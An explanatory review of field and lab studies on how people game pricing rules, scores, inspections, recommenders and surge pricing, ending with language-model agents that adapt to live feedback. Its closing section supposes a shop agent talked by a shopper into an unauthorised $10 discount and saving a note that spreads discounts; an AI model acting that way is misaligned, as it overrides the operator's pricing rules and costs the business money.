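A positive number means that customers bought more if they had not recently seen a large coupon. The biggest differences are the least certain. Fewer than one customer in 1,000 bought on any given day, and seven random coupons in a row are all small only one time in 128. If the researchers used only days that followed a full week of random coupons, the small-coupon group for the 137% figure would contain about 2,300 cases and, at the average rate, two or three purchases at most. The three-day comparison uses far more cases and shows little difference.

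Even a reliable difference would not prove that customers wait for another 20% coupon. They might instead find 12% disappointing after seeing 20%, or some might already have used the 20% coupon and need nothing more.

Baek and colleagues also calculated the best long-run policy for a customer who remembers only the best coupon of the past few days. The policy sends poor coupons until the customer has forgotten the last good one, then sends one good coupon. With a three-day memory, it might offer 15% for three days, 12% for three days and 20% on the seventh. The model assumes that customers don't anticipate future coupons. Real customers who noticed that 20% came every seventh day could wait for it, and the policy might then no longer be the best.

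### How many customers already wait

In *Are Consumers Strategic?*, Li, Granados and Netessine (2014) used airlines' posted fares and booking records to estimate what share of customers are strategic, meaning that they delay purchases in the hope of a lower price. In the middle half of the markets they studied, the estimated share was between 5.2% and 19.2%. It was higher on short trips with attractive alternatives. The researchers had to infer these shares because booking records do not show why someone booked late. They modeled how patient and impatient customers would behave, under several assumptions about how well customers foresee prices, and then estimated what mix of the two would best explain the bookings.

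Moon, Bimpikis and Mendelson (2018), in *Randomized Markdowns and Online Monitoring*, used a similar method on customer records from a North American specialty retailer. They classified about 18% of customers as bargain hunters, for whom one more visit to the website each month costs about $2 in time and trouble. For other customers, the cost ranged up to more than $25. If one extra visit is enough to collect a $10 coupon, waiting is worthwhile for the bargain hunters but not for the customers with the highest costs. This matches the simple model of strategic classification, in which people change their behavior only if the reward exceeds the cost.

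Moon and colleagues' estimate that 18% of people look for discounts can be consistent with the tiny changes at Alibaba, because the Alibaba experiment measures only how much one coupon adds to that behavior. Committed bargain hunters would be in both of Alibaba's groups, so the difference between the groups would not include what they already did. The small effect is therefore weak evidence that few customers wait for a discount.

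Customers who wait for a lower price do not always cost the seller money. Li and colleagues found that the effect on airline revenue varied by market. According to the University of Michigan's *Outsmarting the airlines on price could get harder*, airlines benefited from these customers on leisure routes and lost more from them on business routes. This is likely because many leisure travelers would not have paid the first price, so their waiting gives the airline a second chance to sell them a seat. Business travelers who wait would more often have paid the full fare, like the customers in the coupon shop who learned to leave their carts.

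Jun Li also said that airline pricing algorithms did not account for this behavior, and that the right strategy could raise revenue by 3% to 5%. An algorithm that ignores waiting can set prices too low. Suppose an item costs a shop $70, 40 visitors would pay $100 for it, and another 10 would pay only $90. The shop would earn a profit of $1,200 at the higher price and $1,000 at the lower one. If 8 of the 40 wait because they have seen the price fall before, the shop would earn $960 from 32 sales at $100, or $1,000 from 50 sales at $90. An agent that compared these profits would choose $90, although the shop would earn $1,200 if it kept the price at $100 and the 8 stopped waiting.

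*Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) analyzes this kind of bias for an agent that sells a fixed stock online, bidding for clicks and setting bundle discounts while some customers wait for a better discount. It reviews earlier work which found that the advantage of committing to a price over adjusting it to demand grows with the share of strategic customers. Another known remedy is to let prices move in only one direction. Li and colleagues estimated that a commitment never to lower fares was more likely to help airlines in business markets than in leisure markets, where it could reduce revenue.

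## Field studies of scores and inspections that people learn to beat

The retailers in the coupon experiments never told customers that a full cart could earn a discount, so researchers had to infer why behavior changed. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes a field experiment in Kenya in which only some participants saw the exact formula that set their payments. The researchers also paid people to change one behavior at a time, which let them estimate how hard each behavior is to fake and design a rule that accounts for the faking.

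The experiment imitated digital credit, in which a lender's app scores applicants by how they use their phones. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Some borrowers try to work out what the apps reward. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster had studied one lender's approvals for months with 30 SIM cards, then taken $30,000 in a day and disappeared. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they paid participants according to their scores instead.

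### What it costs to fake a behavior

The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research lab in Nairobi, to install an app on the phones of 1,557 people. The app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as calls, texts, battery level and location. Each week it offered every participant a randomly chosen challenge. In some weeks it paid a flat amount whatever people did, so the researchers could observe their natural behavior. In others it paid for a single behavior, for example 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent in the evening, up to a limit of 1,000 shillings. A few challenges deducted money instead. Participants had to accept a challenge before they saw it, so its terms could not affect who accepted.

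The researchers assumed that changing a behavior by *s* units costs a person *cs*²/2 cents, where *c* is the manipulation cost of that behavior. Someone who earns β cents per unit then changes the behavior by β/*c*. The response in the 2020 credit simulation has the same form, with ε in place of 1/*c*, but here *c* comes from data and differs between behaviors.

| Behavior | Manipulation cost *c* | Predicted change if each unit pays one cent |
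|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received, 6 to 10 p.m. | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Texts are easier to fake than calls, and outgoing texts and calls are easier to fake than incoming ones, which need someone else's help. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found faking about 9% easier than others did, and someone at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

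The payments clearly changed behavior overall, but the estimates for single behaviors are imprecise. For example, comparing weeks directly gives an estimate of 24.5 extra texts for each cent paid per text, with a standard error of 16.1. The response grew roughly in proportion to the payment, as the cost formula implies, but people reacted less to deductions than to rewards.

### Fitting a rule to the behavior it will cause

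An ordinary method chooses the weights that best fit behavior as it was before anyone had a reason to fake it. The researchers used LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak predictors. Their robust estimator starts from a candidate rule, predicts how each person would shift under it, and measures how well the rule fits the shifted behavior. It then searches for the rule with the best fit after the shift. In symbols, it chooses the constant α and the weights β to minimize the average of

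(*y*ᵢ − α − β·(*x*ᵢ + *C*ᵢ⁻¹β))².

Here *y*ᵢ is the payment that person *i* should receive, *x*ᵢ is the person's natural behavior, and *C*ᵢ contains the person's manipulation costs, so *C*ᵢ⁻¹β is the predicted shift in behavior. The result is the performatively optimal rule if the estimated response is correct.

If everyone shifted by the same amount, the constant could absorb the change. The damage comes from differences in how much people fake. Suppose a rule uses one behavior *x*, which has a variance of 1, and the right payment is *x* plus some unpredictable noise. Each person shifts by γβ, where γ has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to everything else. With the best constant, and leaving out the noise, the average squared error is

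(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the loss from giving the behavior too little weight, and the second is the loss from unequal faking. The ordinary rule sets β to 1 and has an error of 1. The robust rule sets β to 0.59 and has an error of 0.29. Retraining the ordinary rule gives weights of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61 and eventually settles at the stable rule of 0.68, whose error of 0.32 achieves most of the robust rule's improvement.

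If the people who find faking easy tend to be those the operator wants to reward, faking also carries information about whom to reward, so the robust method puts more weight on behaviors that are easy to fake.

### The income rule

In the last phase, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. The researchers randomly assigned an ordinary or a robust rule, and either hid the rule or disclosed it. When the rule was hidden, participants knew only what the app was trying to guess and the maximum payment. When it was disclosed, they also saw the formula in plain words and a calculator that showed how much different behavior would earn. Nobody who had seen a disclosed rule for a characteristic later received a hidden rule for the same one.

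After the experiment, the researchers estimated the rules again with corrected costs. Björkegren and colleagues give these income rules in their online appendix of August 2026:

| Cents added to the payment | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each text sent | −0.499 | −0.101 |
| Each text received | +0.141 | 0 |
| Each evening text | 0 | −0.120 |
| Each call made | +0.657 | +0.531 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are harder to fake, and greatly reduces the weight on texts. Based on the estimated costs, a typical participant who saw the ordinary rule would send about 14 fewer texts, receive 4 more, make one more call and gain about 9 cents. Under the robust rule, the participant would gain about 1 cent.

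The next table compares predicted and realized errors, measured as the root mean squared difference, in dollars, between what the rule paid people and what it should have paid given their actual income.

| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted for the re-estimated rules, hidden | 3.572 | 3.584 |
| Predicted for the re-estimated rules, disclosed | 3.876 | 3.591 |
| Predicted for the deployed rules, disclosed | 3.702 | 3.591 |
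| Realized, hidden | 3.549 | 3.525 |
| Realized, disclosed | 3.675 | 3.484 |

The model predicts that disclosure raises the ordinary rule's error by 8.5% and the robust rule's by 0.2%. In the experiment, the ordinary rule's error rose by 3.6% and the robust rule's fell by 1.2%. The observed gap of 19 cents between the two disclosed rules could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.495), because it is based on only 90 participant-weeks with the ordinary rule and 74 with the robust one.

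Phone use also predicts income poorly in this group. It explained less than 3% of the variation, so paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error of roughly $3.60, close to every figure in the table. A typical gain of 9 cents is far too small to raise the error by 30 cents, so nearly all of the predicted increase must come from a few people who the model predicts will fake far more than the rest. The income rule therefore illustrates the method clearly but is weak evidence that it works.

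### The cost of disclosing a rule

The evidence is stronger when the researchers combine all the rules they deployed, which covered eight characteristics, including intelligence, marital status and technical skill.

| Realized error, all rules | Ordinary rules | Robust rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | $3.780 | $3.710 |
| Disclosed | $4.641 | $4.130 |

Disclosure raised the error of the ordinary rules by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Among disclosed rules, the robust ones had 11% lower error than the ordinary ones (*p* = 0.021). Participants' behavior was also consistent with people learning to beat the rules, though few of the individual changes were statistically significant. When participants could see the rule, 75% of the estimated changes were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 39% when they had to guess.

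Björkegren and colleagues put the loss at only 9.3% when an operator switches from a hidden ordinary rule to a disclosed robust one. Robust rules performed 11% worse when disclosed than when hidden. The July 2023 version of the study, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, reported losses of 17% for ordinary rules and 6% for robust ones, but the later figures replace these. The 2026 appendix contains the same combined errors as the 2025 version.

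The 23% may overstate how much disclosing a typical rule increases its error. When choosing what the app would guess, the researchers favored characteristics for which the ordinary and robust rules differed, and these tend to be the ones whose ordinary rules are easiest to game. Many participants had also had practice, because they had earlier received payments for the behaviors that the later rules rewarded. In a check that left those people out, error fell with disclosure, from $5.12 to $4.68 for the ordinary rules and from $4.41 to $4.11 for the robust rules. The figures for hidden rules are very uncertain in this smaller group, so the fall may mean little. The robust rules still had a lower error than the ordinary rules when both were disclosed, so the check supports their advantage more than it supports the 23%.

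The researchers also found that they had deployed rules based on cost estimates that were not the best fit to the data, and that until the last week they had miscalculated how much people differ in their ability to fake. According to the final model, the typical deployed rule still achieved 90% of the improvement the corrected rule would have brought. The model overestimated how much disclosure would hurt ordinary rules, predicting a combined error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the method works by avoiding rules that are easy to game, and that it may not need precise cost estimates.

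Surveys are a cheaper way than experiments to get rough estimates of how hard behaviors are to fake. The researchers asked 158 online workers and 13 experts to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments. The guesses implied that calls were 1.4 times as hard to fake as texts, while the ratio measured in the experiment was 14. Still, an income rule built from the guesses had a predicted error of $3.644 after disclosure, much closer to the robust rule's error than to the ordinary rule's. The guesses did not improve the rule for intelligence.

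Retraining was a less reliable substitute for the robust rule. In simulations with the estimated costs, an ordinary rule performed nearly as well as the robust one after about four rounds of retraining, then got worse. For intelligence, it ended up performing worse than if it had never been retrained.

### Inspections that taught vendors how to hide fish

Unlike the participants in Kenya, who could read a disclosed rule on their phones, fish vendors in Chile had to learn the inspectors' habits from experience. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) studied the ban in 2015 with Sernapesca, the national fish service. The fine for selling hake was $200, about two weeks' earnings for a vendor.

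The vendors work in groups called circuits, which rotate between outdoor markets on fixed days of the week. The researchers randomly assigned 83 of 106 circuits to inspections. They varied whether a circuit's visits followed a predictable schedule or fell on different days and, separately, whether it had one visit a week or several. Fines are a poor measure of illegal sales when vendors hide the fish, so the researchers sent mystery shoppers, who posed as customers and tried to buy hake.

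Inspections reduced hake sales but did not end them. Where visits were predictable, vendors moved their sales to other days and markets, and the inspections became less effective over time. Many vendors hid their hake but kept selling it. Frequent inspections were less effective than infrequent ones.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which each visit leads the vendor to expect more visits but also lets the vendor learn how inspectors search. Suppose a vendor can make $30 a day from hake and expects an inspection one day in five. The expected fine for selling openly is $40 a day, so the vendor doesn't sell. After a few visits, the vendor notices that inspectors rarely check the coolers at the back of the stall. If hiding the fish there takes $5 worth of effort and halves the chance of a fine, the expected cost of selling falls to $25 a day, which is less than the $30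 the vendor would make.

In the researchers' simulation, frequent inspections work better than infrequent ones at first and worse from about the 12th period to the 24th. After that they work better again, because there is a limit to how well vendors can hide fish. The advantage of fewer visits may therefore apply to a month-long ban but not to permanent inspections. The schedule and frequency of inspections were assigned at random, so we can conclude that they mattered. The evidence that vendors' learning was the reason is less direct, though the shoppers' records of when vendors began hiding fish are consistent with that explanation.

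The government also tried to reduce demand with letters, flyers and posters asking consumers to respect the ban. In an earlier version of the study, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) reported that this campaign achieved two-thirds of the gains of the most effective inspection scheme. The campaign made selling hake less profitable without giving vendors a schedule to learn, and the government later expanded it.

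### Poverty scores that stop just below the cutoff

Colombia used a poverty score, based on household interviews, to decide who could receive social benefits such as health insurance. Households qualified if they scored below a cutoff. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the cutoff when local officials received the formula for calculating the score. Economists call such a pile-up on the favorable side of a cutoff "bunching."

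Officials appear to have caused much of the manipulation. Some local politicians had already timed the interviews around elections, and the break at the cutoff was larger where mayoral races were closer. In their 2010 version, Camacho and Conover write that some households had their scores lowered. The robust estimator used in Kenya assumes that people bear the burden of faking their own behavior. It would need a different estimate of that burden for an official who can change many households' answers.

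Bunching reveals manipulation because the number of households should change gradually with the score if nobody interferes. Suppose the rest of the distribution suggests that there should be 1,200 households in each of two equally wide bands on either side of the cutoff, but 1,600 score just below it and 1,000 just above. The favorable side then has about 400 extra households. Only 200 are missing from the band just above, so the others must have come from higher scores. This calculation estimates how many households moved, but not which ones.

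A recession or a change in family size would be unlikely to produce a break exactly at an administrative cutoff, so bunching there is strong evidence that someone responded to the eligibility rule. The evidence that releasing the formula caused the bunching is weaker because it depends on timing. If benefits had become more valuable in the same period, officials would have had a new reason to lower scores. The Kenyan experiment avoids this problem because it randomized who saw the formula.

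The researchers in Kenya also knew each participant's reported income, so they could measure how much disclosing the rule worsened its decisions. A count of extra households below a cutoff does not show how many were too well off to deserve the benefits. Bunching also would not have revealed the faking in Kenya, because payments there rose gradually with each call, with no cutoff.

The Colombian data, however, span several years of a national program in which eligibility affected people's access to health insurance. The Kenyan participants could earn at most about $10 from each weekly challenge and had less than a week to complete it. People might put more effort into gaming a loan or a benefit, and they would have longer to learn how.

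The Chilean trial combined random assignment with real fines, but inspected vendors could send customers or fish to markets without inspections. Illegal sales would then rise in those markets, and the difference between inspected and uninspected markets would overstate how much the inspections reduced sales overall. To look for sales that had moved, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak mapped the markets and their suppliers across the five regions they studied.

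## Laboratory, survey and observational studies of platform users

Participants in the Kenyan experiment could earn money by changing how they used their phones. Users of music and video platforms have a weaker incentive to change their behavior, since they gain at most better recommendations. The recommender system, the agent that chooses what each user sees or hears next, learns from what people play, skip and rate. Designers of these systems commonly assume that people's reaction to a song depends only on the song, and not on how the system will use that reaction.

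### The music-player experiment

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this assumption with a music player they had built. They reasoned that listeners who care only about the current song would behave the same way whatever they believed about the algorithm. Strategic listeners would also think about the songs they will get later, so their behavior should depend on how they think the algorithm learns and on whether they expect recommendations from it. The experiment randomly varied both beliefs.

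The researchers recruited 750 people online and analyzed the behavior of 657, leaving out those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. They told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend songs to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical taste of the general population. Everyone then listened for five minutes as they would on a service like Spotify. Before a second five-minute session, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. The rest received no new information.

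In fact, the player chose songs at random from the same pool for everyone, so only the participants' beliefs differed. On a real platform, people who press "like" more often soon get different songs, which may change their behavior again.

In the second session, participants who had read about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. (The abstract gives the ratio as 1.9, slightly more than these averages imply.) Compared with receiving no new information, reading about likes and dislikes increased the number of ratings by 2.9, and reading about listening time reduced it by 3.0.

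Participants who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who did not, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and spent almost a fifth less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these participants were sorting through songs quickly to train the algorithm, instead of staying with the ones they enjoyed.

### Strategic listening or a wish to please

Participants sometimes guess what researchers hope to see and act accordingly. Someone who reads that an algorithm relies on likes may press "like" more often only to match what they think the researchers want. Cen and colleagues argue that this cannot explain most of their results.

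They point out that the instructions about listening time never mentioned likes, yet people who read them gave fewer ratings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a participant who wanted to help and had just read that listening time mattered more might well concentrate on listening and stop rating.

The effect of expecting recommendations is more convincing. Each participant saw only one description of the study, so they would have struggled to guess what the researchers were comparing, and the description did not suggest any particular behavior. The effect was also larger among people who used music recommendations more than once a week, who rated 4.7 more songs when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 more among less frequent users (*p* = 0.03 for the difference). Frequent users presumably care more about good recommendations, although they may also be quicker with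 the controls. Still, people who knew they would have to judge an algorithm's suggestions may simply have taken the task more seriously.

Cen and colleagues also argue that a wish to please would not have led younger and older participants to respond differently. But the only significant difference between the age groups was in fast skips (*p* = 0.03), and people with different habits might try to please in different ways.

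If participants were acting strategically, information about how the algorithm learns should have had less effect on people who expected no recommendations, because they gained nothing by sending it clearer signals. The experiment found no significant difference of this kind. Cen and colleagues call this result surprising, and it is the biggest difficulty for the strategic explanation. They suggest that participants believed likes were the best signal whatever the instructions said. This could explain why people who expected recommendations gave more ratings in every group, but not why the instructions changed the behavior of people who expected none. Those participants may have been following habits from real platforms or trying to be helpful.

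The experiment was also too small to show reliably whether the effect differed between people who did and did not expect recommendations. The overall effect was 2.9 ratings, with a standard error of 0.7. Estimating the effect separately for each group would give standard errors of about 1.0, and about 1.4 for the difference between the groups. If the true effects were 4.3 and 1.5 ratings, the experiment would have had only about an even chance of detecting the difference. Four times as many participants would halve the standard errors.

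The experiment is therefore good evidence that people adjust their behavior to their beliefs about an algorithm, but weaker evidence that they do so to get better recommendations. Whatever their motive, the adjustment would cause trouble for an agent that tries to raise the number of likes. Cen and colleagues give the example of a platform that tests a new algorithm and sees more likes. Users might prefer the new recommendations, or they might dislike them and press "like" more often to correct them.

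### What users say they do

After the listening sessions, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. One had given a thumbs-up during the study to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they wanted to hear similar bands. Others browsed privately, or kept several accounts so that a link from a friend would not affect their recommendations. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers ten times, each in a separate session. On average, it classified 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. The strategic share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across the ten sessions, so 47% is only a rough estimate.

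Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata surveyed TikTok users in the United States for *Recommending to Strategic Users* (2023). They analyzed only 100 complete responses, although they call the survey large-scale, and the respondents were online workers who were older than typical TikTok users. With so few people, chance alone could move a result by 10 percentage points in either direction. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) includes a larger survey of 591 people, of whom 234 answered questions about TikTok and 392 about Netflix.

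| Survey | Platform | Reported behavior | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cen and colleagues | Any | Changing behavior to influence later recommendations | 47% |
| Haupt and colleagues | TikTok | Doing something to curate their feed | About 60% |
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* | TikTok | Rating items to see more or fewer like them | 53% |
| | Netflix | The same | 54% |
| | TikTok | Scrolling faster past unwanted items, or changing how they treat other items | 51% |
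| | Netflix | The same | 31% |

These answers do not show how often people behave this way, because someone who did it once last year and someone who does it every evening can both answer yes. Cen and colleagues' question also included two examples of strategic behavior, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

The answers also do not show how much the behavior distorts a platform's data. A user who enjoys a video and presses "like" to get more of the same leaves the same record as one who presses it only because they enjoyed the video. The data are misleading only if the user would have acted differently under another system, and people may not know whether they would. Haupt and colleagues addressed this more directly by asking what users would do if TikTok offered a private mode that did not affect recommendations. About 30% said they would watch different things. Eighteen of the 100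 respondents gave reasons related to their feed, such as not wanting to clog it or wanting to explore. Another ten wanted to watch things they now avoid, such as embarrassing videos, which has more to do with privacy.

Haupt and colleagues also modeled how strategic viewing could harm people with unusual tastes. If the platform assumes that people's views reflect their true tastes, these people may avoid popular videos they would enjoy, because watching one could lead the platform to treat them as mainstream viewers. The platform could reduce the problem by ignoring views of popular videos and telling users that it does so.

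Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones in studies of strategic behavior. The questions in the larger survey were also put to "digital twins", language-model simulations of the participants built from their earlier survey answers. Of the Netflix twins, 99.5% reported rating items to influence recommendations, compared with 54% of the people they represented. For reactions to unwanted items, the figures were 94% and 31%. Anyone who tests a recommender on such twins could therefore greatly overestimate how strategically its users behave.

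### How ranking moves clicks

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, estimated the performative power of web search engines, which can steer users who are not acting strategically. Eighty-five volunteers installed a browser extension and used Google and Bing as usual. For each search, the extension randomly either left the results page alone or rearranged it before the user saw it. Between September 2023 and January 2024 it recorded 56,971 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

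| Change to the Google results page | Share of its clicks that the result loses |
|---|---|
| Top result moves down one place | 44% |
| Top result moves down two places | 63% |
| Second result moves down one place | 39% |
| Ads and a shopping box appear, top result stays first | 44% |
| Ads and a shopping box appear, top result moves down one place | 66% |

In the first row, the usual top result received 43% of clicks in its normal place and 24% one place lower. The last two rows are less certain because they come from pages that normally include a shopping box, which accounted for only 3.2% of the clicks.

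The researchers designed the study around the European Commission's 2017 antitrust case over Google's promotion of its own shopping service above rivals. In their worked example, a rival gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive while it is one of the top two results. If rearranging the page takes away about 53% of those clicks, Google can redirect about 30% of the rival's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

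These figures measure influence through attention and trust. People click on the top result because they see it first and expect it to be good, not to change later rankings. In every arrangement tested, the first result received the most clicks on average. An agent that ranked results by clicks alone would therefore usually find its own ranking confirmed, much as the bank's loan model did. Clicks still contain some information about quality, because Google's usual top result attracted more clicks in first place than the other results did there.

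The analysis assumes that rearranging one page does not affect what people do on later searches. This is plausible for small, random changes, and feedback from an initial test gave no sign that users noticed them. A lasting change could have a different effect. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) suggests that visitors may rely less on position once they notice that a ranking is poor. An experiment on Bing during the Commission's investigation ended after a week because it made the results noticeably worse.

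Retraining a recommender can prolong the effects of a change in what people see. Luo (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that ran a "sleep reminder" campaign to reduce late-night use. Instead, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the effects lasted for weeks after the experiment. Luo argues that the campaign revealed strong demand for the content it promoted, and that the recommender learned from the resulting data to show more of it. The effects may also have lasted because users formed new viewing habits. Neither explanation requires users to act strategically.

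### Drivers who switch off together

The best documented case of people manipulating a live pricing algorithm comes from Reagan National Airport, near Washington. Uber and Lyft use surge pricing, which raises fares when there are too few drivers for the number of riders. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (2022) quotes a report that drivers at the airport turned off their apps at the same moment, several times a night, waited a minute or two for the fare to rise, and then came back online to collect the higher fare.

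*Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (Schröder, Storch and colleagues, 2020) reports matching evidence in Uber's fares. Fares from the airport rose in a series of short bursts between 8 p.m. and 2 a.m., when traffic was steady. The bursts showed no apparent relationship to the passenger capacity of arriving planes.

The researchers explain the drivers' incentives with a game between two drivers. In the game, the normal fare is $20 and the surge fee can reach $15, depending on how many riders lack an online driver. If one driver stays online while the other goes offline, the online driver is sure to get a rider, while the offline driver gets one only if another rider is left. The table gives a driver's average earnings for different levels of demand, assuming that higher fares do not deter riders.

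| Average number of riders | Both stay on | Only this driver switches off | Only the other driver switches off | Both switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $12.00 | $4.50 | $22.50 | $21.00 |
| 1.5 | $15.00 | $12.50 | $25.00 | $26.25 |
| 1.8 | $18.00 | $21.33 | $26.67 | $31.50 |

With 1.2 riders, each driver does better by staying online, whatever the other does, so the trick fails even though both would gain from it. With 1.5 riders, a driver gains by switching off only if the other does too, so they have to coordinate. With 1.8 riders, a driver gains by switching off whatever the other does, so they need no agreement. If higher fares deter riders, the trick is profitable in fewer situations.

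Schröder and colleagues doubt that limiting the surge fee, one response to the reports from the airport, is an effective remedy. The example supports their doubt, because with 1.8 riders and a maximum fee of $7.50, a driver still earns more by switching off alone ($18.67) than when both drivers stay on ($18).

The researchers also collected about 28 million fare estimates from 137 routes in 59 urban areas over less than four weeks in 2019. They found bursts like those at the airport in several other cities, including Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago and New York. They consider artificial shortages a likely cause but acknowledge that they cannot prove it from the fares, because they could not see how many drivers were online. Sudden changes in demand, or drivers individually deciding to wait for a better fare, might produce similar bursts. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (2026), a study of ride-hailing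 policies, notes that empirical work has observed drivers without varying what they know about the pricing rule. The airport case therefore shows that drivers can exploit the rule, but not how much of their behavior depends on understanding it.

### Creators and recommendations

Video creators also respond to recommender systems. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, using a large video platform whose users both watch and upload. For eight days in January 2021, the platform stopped recommending a random selection of its most popular creators to a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The selected creators made up less than 0.05% of all creators. Another tenth of users served as the comparison group.

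The average popularity of the creators that the first group saw fell by about 26%. These users spent 1.34% less time watching but uploaded 2.71% more videos, and their uploads attracted about as much engagement as the comparison group's. An agent that maximized watch time would reject this change, although it gave the platform more new videos to recommend.

The experiment changed what the uploaders saw but not how the platform ranked their own videos, so they were not gaming a ranking rule. Zeng and colleagues suggest that seeing very popular creators makes competition look tougher and discourages people from posting. Users who watched less may also have had more time to make videos.

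The evidence that creators adapt what they make to suit an algorithm is weaker. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2022) cites reports about a 2018 change to Facebook's main feed. The chief executive of the media company BuzzFeed warned that the new feed was boosting junk and divisive content, and negative political messaging increased in Poland. No comparison group shows what publishers and parties would have posted without the change.

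Creators may also put less work into each video. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues prove in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* that, in their model, standard learning algorithms drive creators' effort toward zero over time because they take too long to reward good work. An eight-day experiment is too short to test for this decline.

### From possible responses to measured ones

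The music player experiment is the best evidence here that people can adapt to what they believe about an algorithm, because the groups differed only in their beliefs. It is a poor guide to how much people adapt at home, since participants who had read about likes rated a song every 26 seconds in a session with little else to do. The surveys suggest that many users do adapt on real platforms, and the airport case shows a group of drivers doing so for money, but neither measures the size of the response.

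The search and creator experiments measured how much behavior changed on running services, but the changes came from what people saw, not from attempts to influence the system. The Alibaba experiment also measured the size of a response, though the motive remained uncertain. To measure how much people respond strategically, a platform could explain its recommendation rule to randomly chosen users and follow them for months. It would also need to give some of them fixed recommendations, since otherwise their behavior would change what they saw.

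Even a good estimate of how many people respond would not be enough to predict the effect on a live metric. If 47% of users gave a strategic rating one time in 50, fewer than 1% of all ratings would be strategic. The drivers at one airport are a tiny share of all drivers, but they can raise the fare for every rider there by turning off their apps at the same time.

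## Tests of language-model agents that act on live feedback

The agents in those platform studies ranked songs, ordered search results or set fares. Companies now also use language models, neural networks that produce text, as agents that answer customers, make bookings and run shops. These agents influence people through what they write, and can be influenced by the replies.

### How companies tune deployed agents

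AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, publishes advice for companies that run such agents. Its *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement* recommends collecting automated quality scores, users' ratings and comments, behavior such as abandoned tasks and repeated attempts, and business results such as the share of visitors who buy. It also recommends linking each signal to a specific version of the agent, then changing the agent and comparing the metrics before and after the change.

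The coupon shop shows why such a comparison is weak. If a team had reworded the emails between the two periods, it would have credited the new wording with the rise in the recovery rate, when the rise came from shoppers learning to wait.

The AWS page *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* advises teams to test new prompts (a model's written instructions) on stored examples, then release the best one gradually. It warns against agents that modify themselves while in use, because noisy feedback can make them worse and a bad automatic update reaches every running copy. Testing on stored conversations catches many faults, but it cannot measure how people will respond to the new version, because the people in those conversations were responding to the old one. Lucas had the same objection to testing economic policies on old data.

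An agent that tunes itself can also go wrong when nobody responds to it. *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), from researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, describes a system that repeatedly refined its own prompts for detecting symptoms in clinical text. The share of true cases it found swung between 100% and zero from one round to the next. For brain fog after Covid, which had a prevalence of 3%, the system reached 95% accuracy while finding no cases. No patient was reacting to the system, so swings in an agent's metric alone don't show that people are adapting to it.

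### Changing a policy in the middle of a task

In the theory of repeated retraining, a policy changes only when the operator fits new parameters. A language model's behavior also depends on its context, the text it is working from, such as its instructions, earlier messages, the results of its actions and its own notes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that a model can therefore adapt to feedback while in use, even with fixed parameters.

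Suppose the coupon shop used such an agent. A shopper could write that a loyal customer deserves $10 off, and the agent might agree within seconds. Other shoppers would still pay full price, because each conversation has its own context. But if the agent saved a note that discounts close sales and read it in later conversations, other shoppers might get offers too.

The 2020 convergence theorem measures a change in the model by the distance between parameters. Here that distance would be zero, because the parameters θ would stay the same throughout even though the agent's behavior had changed. We could count the text as part of the policy, but a small edit can have a large effect. Deleting "never" from "never offer discounts" reverses the rule, so we have little reason to expect people's response to vary smoothly with the text.

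*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) models a conversation between a user and a language model in which each message depends on the other party's last one. It cites evidence that people reword their prompts to get better results and use a model less after seeing it make errors. The paper only describes adaptation within one conversation, so it does not cover a customer who returns a week later with a better argument.

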